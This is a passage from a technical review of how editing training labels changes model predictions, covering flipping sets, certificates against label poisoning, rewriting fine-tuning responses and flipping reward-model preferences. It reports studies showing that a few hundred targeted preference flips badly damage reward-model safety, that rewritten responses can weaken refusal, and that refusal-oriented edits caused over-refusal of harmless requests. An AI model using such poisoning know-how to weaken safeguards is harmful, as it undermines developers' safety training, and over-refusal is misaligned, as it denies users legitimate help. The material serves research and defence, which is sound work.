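Relabelling needed between a fifth and an eighth as many examples as removal did, since each edit both takes support from one class and adds it to the other. On movie reviews, the average was 2.0% of the training data, so at least some predictions needed more than the limit stated in the abstract.

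These sets are also not proven to be the smallest. Repeating the search gave the deletion method much smaller sets. In Yang, Jain and Wallace's experiments, for example, the average set for movie reviews represented as word counts fell from 247 to 151 examples. The relabelling algorithm makes only one pass, so repeating its search might shrink its sets too.

The size of the set can show whether a prediction depends on only a few labels, which the predicted probability does not. On movie reviews, the two measures were closely related, and confident predictions needed many edits. In the hate-speech data, however, Yang and colleagues found posts that the model classified with high confidence even though changing a handful of labels could reverse the result. A probability near 1 describes the confidence of this particular model, and that confidence may come from very few examples.

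### Retraining at every step in neural networks

Kim, Mitchell and Wang search for flipping sets in small neural networks. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they retrain after every proposed change, so they have confirmed every set they report. They use the estimates only to choose which labels to try first.

There are two ways to rank the training examples. One treats the model as a linear regression and uses the weights $z_i$ from Meyer's method. The justification is that a network built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, behaves like a linear model as long as the same units stay active. The other ranking compares which units are active for the training example and for the test case. If most of the same units respond to both, the network handles the two inputs similarly. In this comparison, a unit's weight halves with each layer further from the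 output.

Kim and colleagues rescale and average the two scores, discard the examples whose labels are not allowed to change, flip the top-ranked label, and retrain the network. If it still makes the original prediction, they flip the top two labels and retrain, and so on up to a limit of 0.1% of the training data. As they describe it, the linear score uses only the size of the weight. Meyer's exact method also uses the sign, because without it a highly ranked label may be one whose change strengthens the prediction.

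On three small datasets with a budget of one label, they could check the method against the truth by trying every permitted label.

| Data | Test cases | Cases that one label can flip | Found by the combined ranking | Found at random | Found by nearest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Student grades | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German credit | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 15 |

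Each method could try only a tenth of the permitted labels. The combined ranking found all but four of the cases where changing a single label could flip the prediction. The linear scores contributed most of these, finding 3, 18 and 38 cases on their own, while the comparison of active units found 1, 15 and 34.

If each prediction had depended on one particular label, the random search, which could try a tenth of the labels, would have succeeded in about 4 of the 38 credit cases. It succeeded in 17, so many of these predictions must have had several labels that could each flip them alone. Yang, Jain and Wallace had warned that a prediction can have more than one flipping set, which complicates any claim that a particular set explains it.

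Four larger datasets covered reoffending, credit-card defaults, bank marketing and incomes, with 200 test cases each. The budget ranged from 4 to 28 labels, and each method had ten attempts at every set size. The combined ranking used its top labels for the first attempt and drew the labels for the other nine from a slightly longer list.

| Data | Largest number of edits | Combined ranking | Random | Nearest inputs |
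|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (Compas) | 4 | 13.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Credit-card defaults | 18 | 9.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Bank marketing | 19 | 12.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Incomes (Adult) | 28 | 22.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The method flipped between 9% and 22% of the predictions, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for the alternatives. In 15 of the 113 successful cases, changing the single top-ranked label was enough. The true shares are probably higher, since Kim and colleagues could not try every set of labels here. A search on the income data took over three minutes on average, nearly all of it spent retraining.

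The combined ranking was compared with weak alternatives, though. Kim and colleagues left out influence functions because one test case on the student data took between just under an hour and 70 hours, depending on the method. The network for that data has two layers of 32 units, with about 2,300 parameters, and 389 training examples. An ordinary computer should be able to form and invert a Hessian of that size within minutes, so the long run times are probably due more to the software than to the method. It is still unknown whether the combined ranking would beat a well-implemented influence function.

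They also fixed the random seeds, so a flip shows that the edit changed the prediction in that training run, but not that it would change the prediction on average over many runs.

### Contesting a decision

Yang, Jain and Wallace proposed flipping sets as a way for people to dispute automated decisions. If a grading program gives a student a poor grade, someone could look up the few training essays the grade depends on and ask whether they belong in the training set. Relabelling makes the argument more direct, because the student can show that correcting a few labels would change the grade.

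The argument requires separate evidence that the labels are wrong. Yang and Yu describe an essay that a model wrongly graded below an A. Relabelling one training essay as an A would have corrected the mistake. They find the training essay more profound than others that received an A and conclude that it obviously deserved one too. But it discusses whether libraries should remove offensive books, while the misgraded essay describes a trip to a roller coaster. Nobody else appears to have regraded the training essay. The search selected it because a higher grade would change the prediction, which is not evidence that it deserved one.

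A flipping set may contain many labels that are not errors. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels and searched for sets of labels whose change would correct the resulting misclassifications. In the hate-speech data, 87% of the labels in these sets were ones they had corrupted. In the loan data, only 34% were, hardly more than the 30% expected in a random selection. When they searched the loan data for examples to delete instead of relabel, the sets were about twice as large, but 63% of the examples in them had corrupted labels. This difference is consistent with the role of the residual, which tends to be large for wrong labels and matters much more for deletions than for label edits.

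Even if every label in the set proves to be wrong, correcting only those labels can still be unfair. The search looks only for labels whose change helps the person complaining, so it leaves in place any wrong labels whose correction would count against them. In the earlier example with four training points, suppose the label at $x = 4$ should have been −1 and the label at $x = 1$ should have been +1. Correcting only the label at $x = 4$ brings the prediction from 1.4 to −0.2 and reverses the decision. Correcting both brings it to 0.2, and the decision stands. A fair review would therefore also check labels whose change would count against the person complaining, ideally with reviewers who don't know which way each correction would push the prediction.

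Yang and colleagues also warn that someone who can edit the training data could use the same search to find which correct labels to falsify to overturn a just decision. They recommend strictly controlling who can change the data and regularly checking its integrity.

### Auditing training data for bias

An organisation can also examine flipping sets for many test cases at once. Yang and Yu trained a classifier to tell chest X-rays with lung opacity from normal ones, then flipped growing shares of the training labels. The average flipping set shrank from 444 members with no labels flipped to 82, 38 and 19 with 10%, 20% and 30% flipped, while accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.84, 0.82 and 0.79. An auditor could therefore use a sharp drop in the size of flipping sets to detect bad labels before accuracy falls much, if they have clean data of the same kind to compare with.

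In another experiment, they deliberately introduced bias by randomly assigning a race to each record in the loan data and relabelling 90% of the qualified Black applicants in the training data as defaulters. For qualified Black applicants whom the model then wrongly rejected, falsified labels made up 60% of the flipping set on average. For wrongly rejected White applicants, the figure was 23%. Since 40% of the applicants were Black and about half of all applicants qualified, about 18% of all the training labels must have been falsified. The sets for White applicants therefore contained only slightly more falsified labels than expected by chance, while those for Black applicants made the cause of the rejections clear. Real bias would be harder to recognise because nobody would have a list of the falsified labels to compare with.

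Kim and colleagues intend their method for auditing single decisions. Their rules can limit the search to training examples from the same protected group and with the same outcome as the person concerned, so that a flip is at least relevant to the suspected bias. They leave it to experts in the social sciences to set the rules and the number of labels that may be biased. The budget of 0.1% in their experiments is an assumption, and a different budget would have changed how many decisions looked fragile.

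Other work searches for label edits that change how a model treats groups. Thandri and Pradhan (2025), in *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*, measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favourable prediction. Using influence functions with logistic regression, they estimate how flipping each training label would change this difference, and rank the labels by that estimate. On most of their datasets, flipping fewer than 5% of the labels in this order removed the difference, while random flipping required close to 50%. On the Compas data, choosing a label took 2.4 seconds with the estimate and 576 seconds with retraining.

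Thandri and Pradhan rank labels by how much flipping them would help close the gap. This ranking gives no evidence about whether a label is wrong, although they describe the selected labels as potentially mislabelled and the procedure as correcting errors. By the time the gap had closed, accuracy had fallen by between 4.8% and 44%, depending on the ranking method. This could mean that many of the flipped labels had been right, or that the labels used to measure accuracy share the same bias. Flipping more labels after the gap closes makes the model start to favour the other group, so the procedure also needs a stopping rule.

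### Proving that no small set can flip a prediction

A confirmed flipping set of 20 labels shows that 20 edits are enough, but a smaller set might also work. Ruling that out requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change to $r$ or fewer labels would alter a given prediction. In linear regression, Meyer's method both finds a flipping set and proves that no smaller one exists. For other models, researchers have usually had to build the model in a special way to make a proof possible.

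The most common design splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate classifier on each and lets them vote. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, set out the reasoning, which goes back to Levine and Feizi in 2021. The rule for splitting the data ignores the labels, so changing one label affects only one classifier and at most one vote. When a vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. If $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction is safe from

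$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

label changes, where the last term accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. With 601 votes for one class and 250 for the next, 175 changes would leave the result at 426 to 425, so the prediction is safe from any 175 edits.

The number of safe edits can never exceed half the number of classifiers, so strong guarantees require many classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 1,000 classifiers were trained on about 50 images each. For half of the test images, their combined prediction was correct and provably would not change if up to 392 training labels were changed. Such small training sets can work because the system can first learn to describe the images without labels.

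The formula assumes that one edit can change any classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose three classifiers all vote for the same class. The formula guarantees safety from only one edit, since two changed votes would reverse the result. But if each classifier needs five edits before its vote changes, reversing the result takes ten, and the prediction is safe from nine. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many edits each classifier needs and then find the fewest edits in total that would change the outcome of the vote.

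To count the edits exactly, they use networks so wide that their training becomes mathematically equivalent to a simpler method. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with a suitable loss predicts by comparing the test case with every training example, using a measure of similarity called the neural tangent kernel. If the penalty on large parameters is also strong enough, every training example gets the same multiplier whatever the labels are. With labels −1 and +1, the predicted class is then the sign of

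$$\sum_i y_i\, Q(x_t, x_i),$$

where $Q$ is the similarity. This is again a weighted sum of labels with weights that do not depend on them. The search from linear regression therefore works unchanged: flip the label that supports the prediction most, then the next, until the prediction changes. With more than two classes the calculation is more involved, but for a single network it remains exact and fast.

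Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training data, with one such network and no vote. The older design with 1,000 classifiers cannot certify a prediction against more than 500 changes. Splitting the data sometimes made predictions less safe. In another version of the method, half of the correctly classified test images were safe from at least 219 changes with ten classifiers, but from at least 173 with 1,000 classifiers.

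Two methods from 2025 were much more limited. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, one was exact but handled only a few hundred training examples. The other gave loose guarantees that could become empty within a few training steps, and researchers had tested it only on small networks. The newer result is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the error is very likely to be at most on the order of $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$. This bound shrinks by a factor of only about 16 as the width grows from a thousand to a million. A prediction close to the decision boundary could therefore flip in a real network after fewer edits than the certificate allows.

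Splitting the training data into parts can reduce accuracy when there are few labels. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes, splitting the labelled papers into 281 parts leaves about four labels in each, fewer than there are classes. Even with 80 parts, the voting system classified only about 40% of the papers correctly, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues generated extra labels within each part, first by spreading its few labels along the links between papers and then by adding the classifier's most confident predictions. Because each part's extra labels come only from its own labels, an edit still affects one vote and the proof still holds.

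## Changing the responses a language model learns from

Flipping sets and certificates both rely on each training example having a short list of possible labels. Language models that write text learn from examples without such a list. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on pairs of an instruction and a response. The instruction is the input and the response plays the part of the label. The loss for one pair is

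$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the response's token number $t$ (a word or part of a word), and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Each token is in effect a class label, drawn from a vocabulary that often has 100,000 entries or more.

### Why a new response is a larger edit than a new class

A HateXplain post has two alternative labels, whereas a 50-token response has about $10^{250}$ alternatives of the same length if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. "Change the response to a refusal" doesn't specify which alternative to use, since refusals differ in wording, length and the reason they give. Anyone asking how the model would have behaved if trained on a different response therefore has to supply the full text of that response or a rule for producing it.

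Replacing a response also changes part of the input, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The gradient for one prompt and response is $\sum_t J_t^\top(p_t - e_{y_t})$, where $p_t$ is the model's vector of probabilities for token $t$, $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and $J_t$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the model's parameters. When a class label changes, $p$ cancels when the old gradient is subtracted from the new one. When a response changes, $p$ cancels only up to and including the first token that differs. If the old response begins "Paris is" and the new one begins "I cannot", the model predicts the second token after "Paris" in one case and after "I" in the other, so the probabilities and derivatives differ. The estimated effect of the edit then depends on how well the model already predicts each response.

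An edit that changes a response's length changes how much the example contributes to the loss, as well as what the model learns from it. For example, replacing a 300-token answer with a 20-token refusal removes 300 terms from the loss and adds 20.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

Earlier studies found that deleting or upweighting training examples selected by influence functions changes a large language model's behaviour little more than doing the same to random examples. This could mean that influence functions select the wrong examples, or that changing an example's weight is too weak an intervention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by changing the same examples in several ways.

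They studied models' tendency to decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. They collected 300 such questions, each with a short response that declines to answer, and measured the average log-probability that a model gave to these responses. For each of four open-weight models with one to seven billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to estimate how each of 64,000 fine-tuning examples influenced this average. They then selected the 1,600 examples with the most positive influence and the 1,600 with the most negative, each group 2.5% of the data.

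They call the two groups "supposedly helpful" and "supposedly harmful" because the scores are only predictions. In one supposedly helpful example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is a refusal. In one supposedly harmful example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar, and the response compares them when it could have admitted ignorance.

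Luo and colleagues changed each group in four ways. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight in the loss, replaced each response with one of 80 stock refusals, or replaced it with one of 20 stock statements of willingness, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." The instructions stayed the same. They also made these changes to random groups of examples. They retrained from the same starting model each time, with the data in the same order, so the results describe one ordering rather than an average over many.

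They tested each model on 1,800 questions at ten points during training, and another language model judged whether it had declined to answer. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects that were not reliably larger than those of making the same change to random examples. Deleting helpful examples or doubling the weight of harmful ones should make a model decline less often, but in several cases it declined more often. Trying other weights, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, produced no consistent pattern.

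Rewriting responses as stock refusals made all four models decline more often, while rewriting them as stock statements of willingness made the models decline less often. Both effects generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined when the new responses were refusals.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
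|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples beat rewriting random ones by 2 to 16 percentage points. In three of the four models, rewriting the harmful examples gave a larger gain than rewriting the helpful ones, as expected if the original responses in the harmful examples answered requests that were better refused. Rewriting helpful examples often had a large early effect that faded, while the effect of rewriting harmful ones tended to build up, so a comparison made early in training could reverse the ranking.

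Along with these gains, the share of refusals that were warranted fell from 74.6% to 63.8% for Qwen3.5-2B with harmful examples rewritten. Luo and colleagues call the drop minor and point out that overall accuracy stayed close to its original level in every model. But if a model correctly declines many more questions and its accuracy hardly changes, it must also be wrongly declining about as many more. Still, the largest gains came on the two kinds of question that dominated the target set, those with no known answer and those with a false premise, and gains were much smaller on subjective or underspecified questions, so the models had not simply learned a general habit of refusing.

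### Why these examples were good places to edit

Both ends of the influence ranking contained many examples about unanswerable questions. To test whether this relevance alone explained the results, Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unanswerable questions from a model's internal activity, then rewrote the responses in the highest-scoring examples. Rewriting them as statements of willingness worked about as well as it did when examples were selected by influence. Rewriting them as refusals added little, probably because many of the responses were already refusals. Replacing one refusal with another is like changing a label to one that is nearly the same.

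They also tried selecting examples by loss, gradient size and several other attribution methods on OLMo2-1B, the smallest of the four models. None had as strong and lasting an effect as influence functions. Ranking by absolute influence, which ignores whether an example is helpful or harmful, also did better than most of the alternatives. Rankings computed on OLMo2-1B generally still beat random selection when used to choose examples for the other three models, which could save most of the computation needed to score examples for a large model.

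### What the influence scores did not forecast

Deleting an example and doubling its weight are both finite versions of the change that an influence function describes, with $\epsilon$ equal to $-1/n$ and $+1/n$ respectively. Rewriting a response is a different kind of change, because the new response has its own gradient, which was not used in the ranking. Luo and colleagues therefore caution against taking the success of rewriting as confirming the influence estimates. Influence scores were used to choose which examples to edit, but the effect of the edits could be seen only by retraining. The scores of the original examples could not have predicted this effect, since rewriting responses as refusals raised the refusal rate whether the original score was positive or negative.

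After choosing the examples, they did calculate how each score would change with the new response. They kept the parameters, the curvature and the gradient for the target questions as they were at the end of the original training run, and replaced only the example's own gradient:

$$\Delta s = \left(H^{-1} g\right)^\top\left(\nabla L(z^*) - \nabla L(z)\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target questions. Apart from its sign and a factor of $1/n$, this is the familiar estimate of a label edit as one removal and one addition. Rewriting responses as refusals raised the scores of all groups. The harmful examples moved furthest, and their scores changed from negative to positive.

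The estimate thus had the right direction, but Luo and colleagues used it only as a diagnostic. They did not rank examples by it or compare its size with the measured change in behaviour. Ranking by $\Delta s$ would test a label-edit estimate more directly and would need only one more gradient for each proposed response.

They did not train a second model on the rewritten data and compare its scores with those of the first, because the curvature and all the gradients would differ between the two models. A difference in scores could therefore not be attributed to the new responses alone. As a fairer check, they sampled many small variations of the parameters around each saved checkpoint, using the same variations for both versions of an example, and measured how closely each version's loss rose and fell with the loss on the target questions. For helpful and harmful examples alike, the loss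 on the version with a refusal followed the target loss more closely throughout training.

### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, using harmful requests instead of unanswerable questions, along with 100 stock refusals that mention safety. They measured safety on the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a benchmark of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Rewriting helpful examples raised the safety score from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.795. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score to 0.779, and deleting them lowered it to 0.784.

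After the responses were rewritten towards refusal, the score on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. When random examples were rewritten instead, it was 0.504. Luo and colleagues interpret the fall as a tendency to refuse too much. That is plausible, but replacing the same examples' responses with statements of willingness also lowered the score to 0.252, which excessive refusal is unlikely to explain. The score on WildJailbreak's harmless requests also rose from 0.644 to 0.764 after the rewriting towards refusal. How much this rewriting harmed the model's handling of harmless requests is therefore less certain than the XSTest score suggests.

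When the aim was to weaken refusal, the advantage of selected examples over random ones varied between benchmarks. Statements of willingness in random examples lowered the WildJailbreak score to 0.346, close to the 0.334 for the helpful examples. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the gap was much wider, with scores of 0.631 for random examples and 0.416 for the helpful ones.

### Flipping which of two responses people preferred

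In another stage of training, the label again has only one alternative. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, which scores responses, and use its scores to train the language model. If the reward model gives the two responses scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the loss when people preferred the first is $-\log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. Flipping the preference changes the gradient by exactly $\nabla r_a - \nabla r_b$, whatever the model currently predicts, so this edit behaves like switching a label between two classes.

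Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, measured the effect of such flips by retraining. They had about 102,000 preference pairs about safety and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find 32 features related to safety. They ranked the pairs by how much more strongly the preferred response showed safe features than the rejected one did, flipped the preferences at the top of the ranking, and trained new reward models. The results for a model with one billion parameters were:

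| Preferences flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, with the largest gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 0.5%, chosen by safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen preferences damaged safety far more than flipping about 5,100 random ones, and the model's judgement of ordinary conversation stayed intact. A model three times the size showed the same pattern, with a safety score of 75.1 after 5% targeted flips and 93.9 after random ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also gives an indication of how much random flipping reward models can tolerate, using a different dataset. Halving the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses required randomly swapping about 16% of preferences for one model and about 33% for a larger one.

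Targeted flips can also improve a reward model by its developers' standards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, even when the other response was unsafe. They flipped the 1,000 preferences that showed this tendency most strongly and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not change measurably. The users may well have preferred the responses they voted for, so the new labels express the developers' policy rather than correct recording mistakes.

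Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to choose which labels to flip. They took 15,000 preference pairs and altered 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. They estimated each label's effect on a separate set of pairs in which the better response was short, flipped the most harmful labels and retrained. Accuracy on that set rose from 49.9% to 59.4% when they flipped as many labels as they had altered, and to 64.1% when they flipped 1.5 times as many. Both results were higher than the 58.5% reached by a model trained on the unaltered data.

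Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips removed a bias towards long responses in the original data. But accuracy on pairs in which the better response was long fell from 44.9% to 38.1%, below the 41.8% of the model trained on unaltered data, so some of the gain may come from a new bias towards short responses. They also asked people to check the 100 most harmful labels in the original data. The reviewers judged 47 of these labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, and they judged 13 of 100 random labels wrong.

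## When the estimate and a real retraining disagree

Researchers who study label edits usually use an estimate to choose which labels to change, then retrain the model to see the actual effect. The estimate and the retrained model often disagree. Sometimes the estimate is inaccurate, which Li and colleagues call approximation error. In other cases the estimate is accurate but for a different quantity from the one that retraining measures, which they call specification mismatch. Better algorithms can reduce approximation error, but a mismatch would remain even if every calculation were exact.

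### Varying one choice at a time

To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues needed a model whose true effects they could compute. They trained a logistic regression, whose loss had a single minimum, on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They varied the measured output, the change to the data and the training process one at a time, and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training images by their effect on each of 1,000 test images. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They repeated the comparison with a small image network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

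| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Tau, logistic regression | Tau, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Output | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Output | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Data change | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Data change | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
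| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

A logit is the raw score a model gives a class before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score among the other classes. Ranking examples by the soft margin always gives the same order as ranking them by the loss, because one is a fixed function of the other. But replacing the loss with the logit reverses the order of about 30% of the pairs, even though every effect is exact. The last row matters most for anyone who discovers a wrong label. It shows that the images with the largest effect after one training step are almost unrelated to those with the largest effect once the model has settled at a new minimum.

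For the small network, removing images and giving them extra weight produced unrelated rankings. The two changes should have moved the test loss in opposite directions, but they did so for only 5% to 11% of the images, when chance alone would give about half. This may be because the network had not finished training. Further training would then shift the test loss in the same direction whether an image lost or gained weight, and this shift could outweigh the effect of the image itself.

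Li and colleagues next held all three choices fixed, so that only approximation error remained. They compared the influence function's estimate of the effect of giving a training image extra weight with the result of re-optimising the logistic regression. The two agreed less as the weight grew from 0.00001 to 0.1. If the training loss is an average, as is usual, a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of the image. Straight-line estimates of the effect of a single training step also got worse as the step grew, except estimates of the logit, which is linear in this model's parameters.

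The choice of output also affected how well the estimates found mislabelled images, and no output was best for both methods tested. Li and colleagues mislabelled 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a larger network, and ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 images with verified labels. With TracIn, 54% of the tenth ranked most harmful had wrong labels when the output was the loss, and 83% when it was the logit. With an influence function, the figures were 65% for the loss, 49% for the logit, and 78% for the hard margin, which did best.

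None of these controlled tests involved a label edit. The results for outputs and training processes probably apply to label edits too, since neither choice is specific to removals. The mismatch between removing an example and relabelling it should be larger than the mismatch between removing it and giving it more weight. To first order, removal and extra weight have equal and opposite effects, so their rankings differ only because real changes are not infinitesimal. Removal and relabelling differ even to first order, because only the effect of removal depends on the residual. An estimate for a label edit should therefore be compared with retraining on the same new label rather than after a removal.

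### A full label change is a finite step

The influence function is exact only for an infinitesimal shift of weight from the old label to the new one. For removals, the resulting error can be large when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, explain that the estimates are then usually too small, because removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. In logistic regression, they correct this by dividing the estimate by $1 - h_i$, where

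$$h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

and $H$ is here the Hessian of the total loss, not the average. The quantity $h_i$, called leverage, is the share of the curvature in the example's direction that comes from the example itself. A leverage of 0.5 doubles the estimate.

They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The corrected estimates were close to the true effects in almost every case, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. The ordinary estimate was also too small when they added a mislabelled picture to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it.

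A label edit in logistic regression doesn't need this correction, because it leaves the curvature at the current parameters unchanged. Applying the correction separately to the removal and the addition would make the estimate worse. In the earlier fit of a line to three points, for example, the ordinary estimate of the edit's effect, −3, was exact. The edited point has leverage 4/9, so dividing the removal by $1 - 4/9$ and the addition by $1 + 4/9$ would change the estimate to −3.308.

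The remaining error comes from changes in the curvature, and in the slope of the predicted probability, as the parameters move. The flipping sets of Yang and colleagues show this error in isolation, because their logistic regression has a single minimum and they estimate and retrain with the same label edits. Even so, for many of the sets, retraining did not flip the prediction. The search stops as soon as the estimated probability crosses the threshold, so even a slight overestimate of the effect can leave the true probability on the wrong side. Editing a few more labels than the estimate requires would leave a margin for error.

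### Many minima and unfinished training

In neural networks, mismatch is the larger problem. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence-function estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

| Part of the gap | How the estimate differs from retraining from scratch |
|---|---|
| Warm start | It looks for a minimum near the existing one, while a fresh run may reach another |
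| Proximity | Damping holds the parameters close to their present values |
| Non-convergence | It leaves out changes that further training would cause without any change to the data |
| Linearisation | It replaces a finite change with a straight line |
| Solver | It solves the equations for the inverse Hessian only approximately |

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence are mismatches, while linearisation and the solver cause approximation error. Bae and colleagues measured all five in a range of models by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. All five were small in logistic regression, but in neural networks the mismatches were larger than the approximation errors, usually by a factor of at least ten.

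"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions in neural networks are fairly accurate estimates of what it calls the proximal Bregman response function, rather than of retraining. This function describes the model obtained by adjusting the existing parameters to the change in one example, while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The table gives the correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and three kinds of reference on handwritten digits.

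| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 is hard to distinguish from zero. A few extreme cases probably account for the −0.55, since the rank correlation for that network was 0.01. The high values in the last column are much harder to attribute to chance.

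Bae and colleagues studied deletions, but one can write the corresponding function for a label edit:

$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta_s) + \frac{1}{n}\big(L(z^*, \theta) - L(z, \theta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the existing parameters and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved. With cross-entropy, minimising $D_i$ amounts to training with the model's own predictions as labels. If the model gives the old label a probability near 1, minimising the first two terms amounts to training on those predictions for every example except the edited one, where the target is the new label.

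The estimate approximates what a company would get if it corrected a deployed model with as little disturbance as possible. Someone contesting a decision usually wants to know what a model would have predicted if it had never learned from the wrong label, and the estimate may be a poor guide to that. But retraining can also mislead. If an unfinished model trains further on corrected data, the extra training may change it more than the correction does. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this case. Another option is to train the model further on the original data for the same number of steps and compare the results.

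Two later papers on language models, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026), keep this interpretation and treat the proximal Bregman response as the quantity to approximate.

Output mismatch also appears in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 with a wrong answer and another 500 with an explanation taken from a different question. They ranked the training examples with four attribution methods and scored how well each ranking found the wrong answers. A random order would score about 0.10. The methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 when the output was the logit or margin of the answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. They also missed the wrong answers when the output was the loss averaged over the whole response, probably because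 the answer is only a small part of the text.

### When the effects of several edits do not add up

Searches for flipping sets add up the estimated effects of single edits. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways such sums go wrong. If a model can learn the same fact from any of 100 examples, removing one changes little, so all 100 can rank below a single example that is the only source of something less important. The model can also learn some things only from several examples together. Both problems apply to relabelling. If 100 similar posts are labelled "hate", editing one leaves 99 with that label, but editing most of them may reverse the prediction.

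The order of training matters too. Guu and colleagues give the example of a test loss of 100 and two training examples that each halve it. Whichever comes first lowers the loss by 50, and the other lowers it by only 25. Their simulator predicts the loss after each step as

$$L_t = \alpha L_{t-1} + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the examples used in that step and come from records of earlier training runs. TracIn and influence functions correspond to the special case in which $\alpha$ is always 1. In fine-tuning language models, the simulator doubled the rank correlation with the true final losses and cut the squared error by 75%. It learns separate numbers for each example, however, so it can't simulate a label edit until some earlier run has included the relabelled example.

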